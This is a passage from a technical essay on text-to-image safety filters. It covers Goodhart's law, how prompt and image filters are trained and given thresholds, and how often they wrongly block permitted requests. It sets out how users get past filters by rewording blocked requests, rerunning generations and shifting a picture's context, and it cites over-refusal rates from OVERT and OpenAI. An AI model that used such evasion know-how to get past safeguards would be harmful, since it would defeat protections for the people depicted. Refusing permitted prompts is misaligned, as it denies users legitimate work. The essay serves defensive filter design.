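### Measure, goal and error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang put the law into a simple equation:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *M* is the measure, *G* the goal and *ξ* the error. They ask what happens to the goal when someone keeps only the options with the highest measures, and keeps fewer and fewer of them. The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur.

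If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between measure and goal among the selected options falls towards zero, but so slowly that selection remains useful. If the errors follow a power law, very large ones are much more common. When the goal is also bounded, stricter selection improves it at first and then makes it worse, and in the limit its expected value is no better than that of a random pick.

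The reason is a property of power laws. Suppose that the probability density of an error of size *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−*β*), with *β* > 3. Among options whose measure is at least *m*, for large *m*, those with a goal of *g* have an average measure of

*m* + (*m* − *g*) / (*β* − 2).

This average goes down as *g* goes up. An option with a low goal value needs a larger error to reach *m*, and under a power law, an error known to be large is likely to exceed the minimum needed by a wide margin. Poor options are therefore overrepresented among the very highest measures. As a rough guide for such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal justifies selecting no fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

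Heavy tails are not always harmful. If the goal's tail is sufficiently heavier than the error's, an option with a very high measure is usually very good.

These figures don't carry over to a filter with a threshold. The theorems are about picking the safest request, while a filter permits every request on one side of a line. If it blocks 2% of requests, it selects the other 98%. Also, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error can't be larger than 1, so it has no heavy tail in the mathematical sense. A developer could convert the scores and the threshold to an unbounded scale, such as log odds, which would change the tail of the error without changing any decision to block or allow.

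The assumptions also fit badly. The main theorems require the error to be independent of the goal, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that in practice it probably is not. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. With normal distributions, the outcome remains mild. In a heavy-tailed example, selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone is not a reliable guide. They also point out that they have not modelled an adversary, which is the case that matters most for a filter. In the theorems nobody wants a bad outcome, whereas a user seeking a forbidden picture deliberately holds *G* low and searches only for a large *ξ*.

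The tail of a filter's error distribution matters when someone keeps rewording a request until it gets through. Suppose two hypothetical filters score requests on an unbounded scale, and their errors have the same standard deviation. The first has normal errors, and the second has heavy-tailed errors (a rescaled Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom). If a forbidden request's true score is two standard deviations inside the blocked zone, the first filter misses 2.3% of its phrasings and the second misses 2.0%, so an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them. If the true score is five standard deviations inside, the first misses about one phrasing in 3.5 million and the second about one in 620. Over a thousand independent attempts at that request, the chance of at least one success is about 0.03% against the first filter and 80% against the second.

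### Repeated attempts

Even a low miss rate offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter misses 2% of the phrasings for a certain forbidden picture. If a user tries twenty phrasings and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. One person's twenty phrasings of a request for the same picture have a lot in common, so a filter that recognises the first will often recognise the others. Suppose the filter catches every phrasing for nine out of ten forbidden pictures and misses 20% of phrasings for the tenth. The average miss rate is still 2%, but the chance of success within twenty attempts, for a picture chosen at random, is 10% × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or about 9.9%. If the filter had the same average miss rate but blocked either all or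 none of the phrasings for each picture, the chance would be 2%, however often the user tried.

Correlation lowers the figure because it concentrates the misses on the pictures that the filter handles badly. One success is enough for each of these pictures, so most of the twenty attempts are unnecessary, while extra attempts don't help with the pictures that the filter handles well. People depicted in the badly handled pictures are still at risk, because at least one of the twenty attempts is almost certain to succeed.

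A user who learns from each refusal can also do better than blind repetition, so the chance of success can exceed 33%. The 2% miss rate is optimistic for reworded requests. The filter in the earlier example misses 45% of them, and at that rate two independent attempts have a 70% chance of at least one success. Success here means only that a text passes the prompt filter, not that a forbidden picture reaches the user.

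### Is this only distribution shift?

A statistician might object that ordinary distribution shift explains this without Goodhart's law. A model trained on one mix of examples does worse on another. The filter was trained on obvious requests but is also used on reworded ones, so it can fail even if nobody is optimising anything.

HateCheck supports the objection because it found weaknesses in those classifiers even though no user was trying to get past them. Researchers wrote its test sentences in advance, without adjusting them to any model's answers. Many people also phrase forbidden requests in ordinary language because that is how they talk. An influx of users from another country could change the mix of requests even if none of them knew a filter existed.

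Goodhart's law adds something only where somebody selects on the proxy, and with filters this happens in two places. Developers do it when they tune on a test. Let the filter from the earlier example, which catches 98% of obvious and 55% of reworded violations, compete with one that catches 94% and 85%:

| Filter | On the test, 5% reworded | In traffic, 60% reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 98% obvious, 55% reworded | 95.9% | 72.2% |
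| 94% obvious, 85% reworded | 93.6% | 88.6% |

A developer who chooses between the filters by their test results releases the first, although the second would catch far more in use. Distribution shift explains why each filter does worse in use than on the test, but the weaker filter was released because the developer selected on the test result. Choosing this way for every new version could push the filter further towards obvious cases.

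Users can also change the mix of requests by rewording those that are blocked. In the same example, the first filter blocks about 96 of every 100 violating requests when 5 of the 100 are reworded. If everyone who was blocked tried once more with a reworded request, reworded requests would rise from 5% to about 51% of all violating attempts. Not everyone would try again, but the calculation shows that a filter can cause much of the shift that makes it fail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang criticise tests on fixed datasets because an algorithm in use changes the data it later receives.

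Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model this kind of selection mathematically. A statistician fits a prediction model to honest data and publishes it. People then alter their own data to get a better prediction, at some cost to themselves, while the true outcome stays the same. Rewording does the same when it lowers *s* and leaves *h* unchanged. If the cost rises with the square of the change, each person alters an input in proportion to its weight in the model divided by the cost of altering it. The prediction then moves in proportion to the squared weight divided by the cost. An input with three times the weight of another therefore produces nine times the error if both cost the same to change. A filter that relies on a few heavily weighted words is vulnerable to rewording, since changing a word takes a user almost no effort.

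The model covers predictions on a continuous scale, whereas a filter decides whether to block or allow a request, and a user whose score is just below the threshold has no reason to lower it further. The model's remedy also works poorly for filters. In the simplest version, everyone distorts the prediction by the same amount, so the statistician can subtract that amount from every prediction. The equivalent for a filter would be a lower threshold, which would block more requests from the many users who aren't trying to get past it.

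An operator can use its logs to see which explanation accounts for more of the misses. If reworded violations are already common among first attempts from accounts the filter has never blocked, the training data probably failed to represent how people write. If they appear mainly after a block on the same account, users are selecting phrasings that get past the filter. Checking for earlier blocks won't identify everyone who does this, because some people learn a working phrasing from someone else. How long a repair lasts depends on the cause. New examples of ordinary phrasing can fix a gap in the data for as long as people's habits stay roughly the same, but users who select phrasings will move on to whatever the retrained filter still misses.

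## Training the prompt filter and setting its threshold

A developer has to close gaps in the training data by adding the missing kinds of request, but also has to hold some kinds back for testing to find out whether the filter learned anything general. The developer therefore has to start by listing the forbidden concepts, writing varied requests for each, and pairing every violating request with a permitted one that closely resembles it. The next steps are to set aside whole concepts and whole kinds of rewording, train the filter on the rest, and finally choose the threshold.

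Latent Guard, a prompt filter from 2024, is a good example of these steps. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports the filter's results on explicit and reworded requests separately, as well as the effect of leaving out parts of the training. The arithmetic of the test still applies, although the filter is old.

### Listing concepts and writing requests

A concept here is a short name for a scene that the generator must not draw, such as "murder". Liu and colleagues collected 723 of them and had a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, write requests around each one. The resulting dataset, CoPro (short for Concepts and Prompts), contains 226,104 prompts. That is exactly four times 56,526, which fits the four versions that they describe:

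- an explicit request that contains the concept
- a version with a synonym in its place
- an adversarial version, in which an optimisation program chose the replacement text
- a safe version without the concept

Latent Guard is less accurate when concepts are missing from its list. On Unsafe Diffusion, a set of prompts from other researchers, its accuracy was 0.794 with the full list of training concepts, 0.600 with a random half of the list and 0.548 with a tenth. An operator can add a concept without retraining, which helps when a new harm appears, but someone has to identify the concept first. Some rules also can't be fully expressed as a list of concepts. No concept can represent a missing consent record, for example, so this kind of filter can enforce only the part of a rule that concerns content.

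When a language model writes all the requests, they can sound alike. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the machine-written prompts in *OVERT*, their test of wrongly refused image requests, may follow fixed patterns and lack the variety of human ones. In *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, a vision-language model instead takes a real picture from the internet and writes a prompt, in English and in Chinese, that should reproduce it. This seems a better source of ordinary phrasing than asking a model for "unsafe prompts", because a description written from a picture is less likely to use the typical terms of a violation.

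The Alibaba researchers then ran every prompt through five image generators and had another model judge the pictures. Of the prompts in the pornographic category, 76.9% produced a violating picture on HunyuanImage 2.1 but only 30.5% on a version of FLUX.2. In the notation used earlier, *h*(*x*) for the same text more than doubled between the two generators. A developer who labels requests by reading them will miss this difference. Generating a few pictures for each request is slower, but it bases the label on the harm in the pictures, and the developer can repeat it whenever the generator changes.

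Automatic paraphrases need checking too, because rewording can change what is being requested. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which trains chatbot filters to score paraphrases consistently, uses a language model to discard those whose meaning has changed. On a standard set of sentence pairs, more than 90% of the pairs the model rated highly similar were in fact highly similar. The researchers also added two sets of paraphrases that people had written and checked by hand.

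### Pairing violations with hard negatives

A hard negative is a permitted training example that closely resembles a violation. Liu and colleagues made theirs by having the language model remove the forbidden concept from each violating request and leave the rest alone. In their example, "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed". The two sentences have the same subject, grammar and length, so the filter can't use those to tell them apart.

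This pair has a weakness, however. The two sentences differ in precisely the word that a word list would look for, so a filter could sort them correctly by learning that word. To prevent this, the training data also needs permitted requests that keep the alarming word, such as one for a man reading a murder mystery on a train. Together with reworded violations, that gives four kinds of example:

| | Typical sign present | Typical sign absent |
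|---|---|---|
| Violating | Obvious request | Reworded request |
| Permitted | Hard negative that keeps the word | Hard negative that keeps the scene |

If the developer leaves out either the permitted examples with the sign or the violating ones without it, the sign remains a good shortcut. In the invented classifier described earlier, the presence of an explicit term multiplied the odds of a violation by 40. Suppose 1% of 10,000 permitted examples contain the term, and the developer adds 2,375 more permitted examples that all contain it. The term now occurs in 20% of the permitted examples and 40% of the violating ones, so its presence only doubles the odds. The classifier has to get the rest of its evidence from elsewhere in the sentence. If it is too small to do that, it will become less accurate.

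CoPro has few examples of the third kind by design, since its safe prompts are violating prompts with the unsafe concept removed, while OVERT consists almost entirely of examples of that kind. A developer could draw on both, but any prompts used for training can no longer be used to test the filter.

*InGuard* provides an example to follow for rules about copyrighted characters. Its benchmark forbids five cartoon characters but permits lookalikes, other characters from the same series, and unrelated characters. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) describes a similar method for pictures. The researchers replaced only the text in each harmful picture with a positive phrase that annotators had chosen from machine-written suggestions, and ended up with 971 permitted pictures. The annotators matter because a small change can still leave the picture harmful.

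### Setting aside concepts and kinds of rewording

Setting aside a random fifth of the examples, the usual way to make a test set, overstates how well the filter works when the data contains paraphrases. If there are ten phrasings of each request, the chance that a phrasing in the test set has none of the other nine in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Almost every test item is therefore a rewording of a training example.

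*InGuard* avoids this by splitting the data by source picture. All prompts derived from one picture, including translations and rewritten versions, stay on the same side of the split, and a further check removes near-duplicates between the two sides. However, this split does not test how the filter handles a kind of phrasing that was absent from training, because the same model wrote the prompts on both sides in the same way.

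A developer can also test the filter on whole concepts and kinds of rewording that were left out of training. Liu and colleagues did both. They trained on 578 concepts and kept another 145 for evaluation. They trained only on explicit requests and their safe versions, 32,528 of each, and used the synonym and adversarial versions only in evaluation.

The 145 concepts were "unseen" only in the sense that the filter had not been trained on them. Liu and colleagues still gave the filter the concepts' names as its list during the test. The test therefore measures how well the filter handles a concept that someone has just added to the list, and provides little evidence about how it would handle a harm that nobody has named.

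They also seem to have let some held-out material influence the filter's single threshold, which they chose using CoPro's validation sets. Those sets include unseen concepts and both kinds of rewording. The effect is probably small, since tuning one number leaves little room for overfitting, but a developer who wants to know how well the filter handles new kinds of rewording should choose the threshold on some kinds and test on others.

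### Contrastive training

Latent Guard uses contrastive training. It learns to place a concept close to the requests that contain it and further from everything else, rather than to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

The image generator's text encoder first turns the concept and the request into vectors. Using the generator's own encoder brings the filter's interpretation of a text closer to the generator's. Liu and colleagues leave the encoder unchanged and train a small layer on top of it, with 1.3 million parameters compared with the encoder's 63 million. The layer weights each word of the request by its relevance to the concept. For "a man gets murdered" and the concept "murder", the last word should get most of the weight.

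Training proceeds in batches of 64 concepts, each with one violating request and its safe version. For each concept, the violating request is the positive, which should move closer. The negatives, which should move away, are the safe version, the 63 violating requests for other concepts and their 63 safe versions, 127 in all. In its usual form, the loss for one concept is

loss = −ln [ *e*^(*p*/*τ*) / ( *e*^(*p*/*τ*) + Σ *e*^(*n*/*τ*) ) ],

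where *p* is the cosine similarity between the concept and its positive, each *n* is the similarity between the concept and one negative, and *τ* is a constant that controls how much the closest negatives count.

A made-up example shows why the hard negative matters so much in this formula. Suppose *τ* is 0.1 and the similarities are 0.8 for the positive, 0.7 for the hard negative and 0 for each of the other 126 negatives. The loss is 0.34, but it would be 0.04 without the hard negative. The hard negative supplies about 90% of the push away from the concept, so in that step the layer learns mainly to tell "murdered" from "kissed".

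Liu and colleagues tested this by training a version without any safe prompts. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen violating request scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one, so 0.5 is chance level. On familiar concepts, leaving out the safe prompts lowered the AUC from 0.985 to 0.922 on explicit requests and from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms. A developer who tested only on explicit requests would have seen a modest loss and might have decided not to write safe prompts, unaware that the filter had lost most of its ability to recognise synonyms. Because the experiment removed both the paired and unpaired safe prompts, it shows that permitted examples are necessary but only suggests that they are useful because of their close resemblance to violating ones.

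The filter compares each new request with every concept on the list and blocks it if any concept is closer than the threshold. The concept vectors can be computed in advance and stored, and comparing a request with 578 of them adds about a millisecond. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) criticises this kind of filter, arguing that a user can search for wording that falls just on the permitted side of the threshold. That is true of any filter with a threshold, but using a fixed list may make the boundary easier to map.

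### What the test results imply

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a word list containing the same concepts and with a language model of 7 billion parameters, which they asked directly whether each prompt was safe. The table gives their accuracies, with a last column calculated from them:

| Filter | Concepts | Accuracy, explicit | Accuracy, synonyms | Implied change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
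| Word list | Familiar | 0.805 | 0.549 | −51 points |
| Word list | Unseen | 0.895 | 0.482 | −83 points |
| Language model | Familiar | 0.747 | 0.764 | +3 points |
| Language model | Unseen | 0.746 | 0.757 | +2 points |
| Latent Guard | Familiar | 0.868 | 0.828 | −8 points |
| Latent Guard | Unseen | 0.867 | 0.824 | −9 points |

Recall is the share of violating requests that a filter catches, or 1 minus the miss rate. The calculation depends on two features of CoPro. Each test set is balanced, with as many violating as permitted prompts (8,172 of each for the familiar concepts). The explicit and synonym sets also share the same permitted prompts. Accuracy on a balanced set is the average of two rates:

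accuracy = (*R* + *A*) / 2,

where *R* is recall and *A* is the share of permitted prompts that the filter allows. Because both sets contain the same permitted prompts, and the filter does not change between them, *A* is the same in both. Any difference in accuracy must come from *R*, and halving has made it look half as large as it is. The word list's accuracy fell by 0.256, so its recall fell by 0.512, or about 51 percentage points.

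The same equation also limits the recall. On explicit requests, *R* + *A* = 1.610, and neither rate can exceed 1, so *A* is at least 0.610. On synonyms, *R* + *A* = 1.098, so recall was probably between 10% and 49%, lower than the accuracy of 0.549 might suggest. Those catches were partly luck, because the synonym for one concept was sometimes another concept on the list.

Latent Guard lost 8 points on synonyms, a real improvement over the 51 points the word list lost. But replacing a word with a synonym is a mild rewording, because the rest of the sentence stays the same and the synonym may be as blunt as the original word. The filter would probably lose at least 8 points on requests that describe the same scene in ordinary language.

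Latent Guard also scored highest on the outside datasets. On Unsafe Diffusion, it scored 0.794, the language model 0.752 and the word list 0.472. On I2P++, which combines a known set of unsafe prompts with harmless photo captions, the scores were 0.701, 0.650 and 0.485. Liu and colleagues chose a new threshold on each dataset for every method that uses one. An operator can't do that with live traffic because the requests aren't labelled, so Latent Guard would probably be less accurate in use. Its AUC, which needs no threshold, was 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.749 on I2P++, compared with 0.985 on its own explicit requests.

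The Latent Guard paper also tests an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier trained on the same data with the same encoder. This classifier scored 0.737 and 0.654 on the two outside datasets. Latent Guard beats it by 5 or 6 points, a much smaller margin than over the word list, so the paired data may account for more of the improvement than the contrastive design does.

### Later filters and safety reasoning models

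The language model in the table was a crude predecessor of today's safety reasoning models, and its accuracy hardly depended on whether the request named the concept. It beat Latent Guard on the adversarial versions, scoring 0.867 against 0.829 on familiar concepts, but it made more errors on explicit requests and took 0.383 seconds per prompt.

Newer models are more accurate, but they may still depend on familiar phrasing. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares models that reason before giving a verdict with smaller ones that output only a label. It scores them by F1, which combines recall with the share of blocked items that were real violations. On harmful text prompts to chatbots, the better reasoning model scored 78.7 and the two label-only models scored 78.0 and 77.8. Reasoning gave a larger lead, 4 or 5 points, when the prompt included a picture. These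 results suggest that reasoning adds little overall on text prompts, but they are averages over mixed prompts, so they don't show how well each model handles reworded ones.

Other recent studies do hold out whole kinds of request from training, though for chatbots rather than image generators. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small classifier built on text embeddings. At its default threshold of 0.25, it caught all 60 prompts from one unfamiliar family of attacks, all 100 from a second and none of the 60 from a third. The combined recall of 73% obscures this difference between families. Most prompts in the third family scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so they would also escape the more sensitive threshold of 0.03 that the study tried.

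*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a similar spread for classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The researchers trained each classifier on all but one dataset, then tested it on the one left out. The simplest classifier caught 97.4% of malicious prompts from familiar sources, but its accuracy on unseen datasets ranged from 97.5% down to 21.7%. More elaborate designs did better on some datasets but not others. One raised the 21.7% to 84.0% but scored 32.9% on the next hardest dataset, where the simplest design scored 40.4%. A developer could not have predicted from the result on familiar sources which datasets the classifier would fail on.

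OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, described earlier, provides the most informative recent figures for image generation. The prompt layer caught 77.2% of the violating pictures in standard mode, but only 47.8% in thinking mode. Selection may explain much of the difference. Thinking mode keeps many violating requests from producing violating pictures, so the requests that still produce them are probably the hardest to recognise from the text. OpenAI doesn't divide the requests into obvious and reworded ones, so nobody outside the company can check this.

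A builder choosing among these designs in 2026 would have reason to prefer a safety reasoning model where the cost allows it, mainly because its policy is easy to change. The builder would still need the held-out test.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that an image service receives one million requests, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, break the rules. The numbers are invented. The table compares two thresholds for the same filter:

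| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating requests caught | 4,500 (90%) | 4,750 (95%) |
| Violating requests missed | 500 | 250 |
| Permitted requests blocked | 9,950 (1%) | 29,850 (3%) |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 31% | 14% |

Lowering the threshold halves the misses and triples the wrongful blocks. For each of the 250 additional catches, the filter wrongly blocks about 80 more requests. Making 80 people rephrase a request may be acceptable if it prevents a sexualised picture of a real person, but it's probably too much if it prevents a picture of a cartoon character that the service has agreed not to draw. A single threshold for all categories will therefore be wrong for most of them.

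An operator can turn such judgments into a threshold. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a wrongful block, the filter should block a request when the odds of a violation exceed 1 to *k*. But a classifier's score usually reflects the mix of examples it was trained on. In a balanced training set, half the examples are violations, while in this traffic only one in 200 is. The operator can correct for the difference by multiplying the odds by 0.005/0.995, or about 0.005. A score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes a probability of about 4% in traffic, and a score of 0.99 becomes about 33%. On the uncorrected scale, the right threshold is about 0.67 for *k* = 100 and about 0.17 for *k* = 1,000.

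The correction assumes that violating requests in traffic resemble those in training, and reworded requests break that assumption. Setting the threshold directly from measured rates is safer. The operator collects, say, 10,000 permitted requests from ordinary use, sorts them by score and puts the threshold at the 100th highest. That gives a false block rate of 1%, plus or minus about 0.2 percentage points. The operator then measures the miss rate at this threshold for each held-out kind of rewording. If one kind has a far higher miss rate than the others, as the third family did in *Reflex-Guard*, the remedy is to train the filter on new examples of that kind rather than lower the threshold, because the filter gives those requests the same scores as harmless ones.

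Everyday requests are important in this step because CoPro's permitted prompts all closely resemble violations and would give a misleading threshold. Latent Guard's accuracy on familiar explicit requests is 0.868, so its miss rate and false block rate add up to 26%. If the two rates were equal, a service with the traffic in the example would wrongly block about 131,000 requests. The actual number would be lower because most people's requests look nothing like a violation, but an operator can't work out how much lower from the published accuracy.

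A filter can also have two thresholds. In the table, 250 violating and 19,900 permitted requests score between the two, about 2% of the traffic. The operator could send only these to a safety reasoning model. If that model caught 80% of the violating requests and wrongly blocked 5% of the permitted ones, the combined system would catch 94% of violations at a false block rate of 1.1%. Those assumed rates may be optimistic, since the filter is least certain about these requests. Reworded requests that score below both thresholds would still get through.

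*InGuard* uses the middle band differently. Its classifier grades requests as unsafe, risky or benign, and the system adjusts the text embeddings of risky requests to try to produce a safe picture instead of refusing. By the paper's measure, the whole system disturbed permitted requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than a conventional pair of filters, depending on the generator, and was about as safe or safer. The reduction can't be credited to the prompt classifier alone because it also reflects later stages of the system.

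### How often filters block permitted requests

Reported false block rates vary widely, mostly because researchers measure them on different requests. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a chatbot filter on seven sets of harmless prompts and finds average false block rates between 1.1% and 1.4%, depending on the underlying model. The average includes mathematics problems and programming tasks, where the filter made no errors. On general instructions, which are closer to what people ask of an image generator, the filter wrongly flagged between 2.9% and 6.1% of prompts.

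*OVERT* is at the other extreme. Cheng and colleagues built 4,600 permitted image prompts in nine categories, among them privacy, violence and self-harm, and deliberately selected prompts that look dangerous. They ran each candidate past an openly available model eight times and kept those that it refused often enough. They also wrote 1,785 harmful prompts as counterparts. Their results for five systems, on a sample of the permitted prompts, were:

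| System | Permitted prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL·E 3, through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL·E 3, through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |

These rates don't reflect everyday use, and they include refusals by image filters as well as prompt filters. A few of the refusals may have been correct, because some prompts labelled "permitted" may not have been. A human check of 100 prompts per category confirmed at least 92% of those labels.

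Across systems and broad categories, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between safety on harmful prompts and refusal of permitted ones. They call this a fundamental trade-off, but the table only partly supports that. DALL·E 3 through the API refused more harmful prompts and fewer permitted ones than Imagen 3. Better training can improve both rates at once, but changing a filter's threshold can't. The difference between the two versions of DALL·E 3 looks more like a change of threshold. The ChatGPT version refused another 19% of the harmful prompts and another 33% of the permitted ones, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that it used the same filters as the API version with a stricter policy.

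In the illegal activities category, the ChatGPT version refused 74% of permitted prompts and 67% of harmful ones, and FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% and 58.4%. Changing the threshold can't fix a filter that ranks harmless requests as riskier than harmful ones. Training on hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that keep the alarming word, is meant to correct this ranking.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce wrongful refusals by having a language model rewrite permitted prompts. In the same category, refusals by the ChatGPT version fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

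For an estimate closer to normal use, the best public source is still the 2025 card for 4o image generation by OpenAI. The company tested its system on prompts from human testers, on machine-written test conversations and on prompts meant to represent real use. The following figures are the complement of its score for not refusing permitted requests:

| Test prompts | Prompt and image filters | With chat model refusals added |
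|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated testing | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The same system had a wrongful refusal rate of 0.4% or 10.1%, depending on who wrote the prompts. For erotic content, where the boundary is hard to draw, the filters alone wrongly refused 8.8% of the human testers' prompts. OpenAI doesn't state whether these percentages are shares of permitted prompts or of all prompts in the test. If they are shares of all prompts, the false block rate as defined here would be higher.

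The hypothetical service with 995,000 permitted requests would wrongly block about 4,000 of them at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, and about 7,000 at 0.7%. The chat model's refusals account for the increase, but they raised OpenAI's safety score on the real-world prompts by only 0.3 percentage points.

When the model came out, OpenAI's head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. A false block rate would be the natural measure of whether that worked, but the cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't give one. They report how many violating pictures the filters catch and how many get through, and a system could improve on both by blocking more.

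Complaints are weak evidence of how often a filter blocks permitted requests, because a single report can't establish a rate. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes asking for six pictures at the "low" moderation setting and getting none. The developer says the same kind of request always succeeds in ChatGPT. A company that builds on someone else's generator can estimate its own rate by saving a few thousand permitted requests from its users, with their agreement, and rerunning them after every change to the filter.

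## Checking the finished image

Rewording a request changes the text that the prompt filter checks. If the generator still draws the same picture, the image filter can catch violations that the prompt filter missed, because it has the same evidence as before. The image filter also accounts for how the particular generator renders a text, which text filters overlook, as Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) point out in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*.

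The reworded request from the earlier example passed the prompt filter and produced a forbidden picture 85% of the time. Adding an image filter that misses 10% of violating pictures lowers the user's chance of success to 8.5% per run. But the user can run the same request again, and each run produces a new picture that the filter may miss. If the filter's errors are independent, twenty runs raise the chance of at least one success to 83%. On average, the filter would block nine pictures before the first success, which gives the operator a warning. Suspending the account after three blocked pictures would cut the chance of success to 27%.

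An image filter also judges harm indirectly, by scoring visible features that were common in its examples of violating images, such as bare skin or blood. It can therefore flag a harmless picture that has many of these features and miss a harmful one that has few.

### Stable Diffusion's original safety checker

The developers of the checker described earlier published 17 concept vectors but not the words behind them. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the words by running lists of candidates through the same model and looking for matches. They identified 15 of the 17 exactly and the other two almost exactly.

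All 17 of the checker's blocked concepts concerned nudity or sexual content. It did not cover violence, so it let through violent pictures of children. A company that relied on it would have needed a second filter for violence, but the documentation did not mention this.

The checker also stored three "special care" concepts, all of them depictions of children. When a picture came close to one of these, the program lowered the thresholds for the other 17. In symbols, it blocked a picture with vector *e* if, for any concept *c*,

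cos(*e*, *c*) > *t*_c − *δ*,

where *t*_c is the threshold for that concept and *δ* is zero unless the picture resembles a special care concept. Stricter treatment of pictures with children is sensible, but lowering the thresholds for sexual concepts does nothing about violence.

The checker also blocked some harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. The model behind the checker happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the stored concepts.

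### Context shift

The checker reduces the whole picture to one vector, so the harmless parts affect the score too. Suppose that the vector is the sum of two parts. The forbidden content contributes a part of length 1 that points the same way as a stored concept, and everything else contributes a part of length *w* at right angles to it. The similarity to the concept is then

1 / √(1 + *w*²).

The similarity is 0.89 for *w* = 0.5, 0.71 for *w* = 1, and 0.45 for *w* = 2. With an invented threshold of 0.6, the checker blocks the first two pictures and misses the third, although all three contain the same forbidden content.

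Rando and colleagues suggested checking the parts of a picture separately or training the model to give explicit content more weight. Checking parts separately gives the filter more chances to flag a permitted picture by mistake. If each of nine parts has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, about 8.6% of permitted pictures will set off at least one. To reduce these false alarms, the developer would have to raise the threshold for each part, and the filter would then miss some of the explicit content that separate checks would otherwise catch.

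Much newer classifiers have the same weakness. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) call it context shift, meaning a change in the harmless parts of a picture that makes a classifier miss the harmful part. For *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (NSFW means "not safe for work"), they used generative AI tools, including openly available image generators, to make 36,000 explicit pictures with varied surroundings. They tested image classifiers on these pictures, including GPT-4o and Gemini, two general-purpose models that accept pictures. The classifiers missed from 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual pictures. The failures also occurred in deployed image and video generators.

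The researchers built the set to study context shift, so these miss rates don't describe everyday traffic. They also depend on the labels. If a synthesised picture takes its label from the prompt but turns out harmless, a filter that rightly passes it is counted as missing a violation. If one picture in ten were mislabelled like this, a perfect filter would show a 10% miss rate. However, the classifier with the lowest miss rate flagged nearly 96% of the same pictures that another often passed, so few of them can have been harmless, unless the first classifier flags too much. A developer who repeats the exercise should have people label a sample by looking at the pictures rather than the prompts.

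### Photographs and generated pictures

Developers trained many of the older image filters on photographs from the web. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested how such filters cope with generated pictures. They collected about 10,000 images, roughly half from a large web collection and half from Lexica, a public gallery of AI-generated pictures, and labelled them by hand in 11 categories. The table gives F1 scores for sexual content:

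| Classifier | Training pictures | Real pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | None of its own (uses CLIP) | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 |

MultiHeaded, the only classifier trained solely on generated pictures, did better on generated pictures than on real ones, so generated pictures are probably not inherently harder to judge. Qu and colleagues traced many of the other classifiers' errors to artistic styles such as painting and to grids of small pictures, both of which were more common among the generated pictures.

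The three people who labelled the images did not always agree, which limits how reliable these scores are. Their agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the classifiers' "errors" must therefore be cases that careful people also dispute.

In a newer study, *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave commercial image editors both human-made and generated pictures to edit. Google's and OpenAI's systems each allowed nearly the same share of edits for both kinds of picture, with a difference of less than two percentage points. Filters may have caught up, but the evidence is thin. The wording of the instruction determined most of the decisions, which would hide a difference in how well the systems recognise the two kinds. The pictures also came from *UnsafeBench*, so the generated ones were made with generators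 from 2024 or earlier.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports that after an explicit-image detector filtered the output, more unsafe pictures remained from newer multimodal generators than from older diffusion models. The detector may miss more of the newer generators' unsafe pictures, or those generators may produce more of them.

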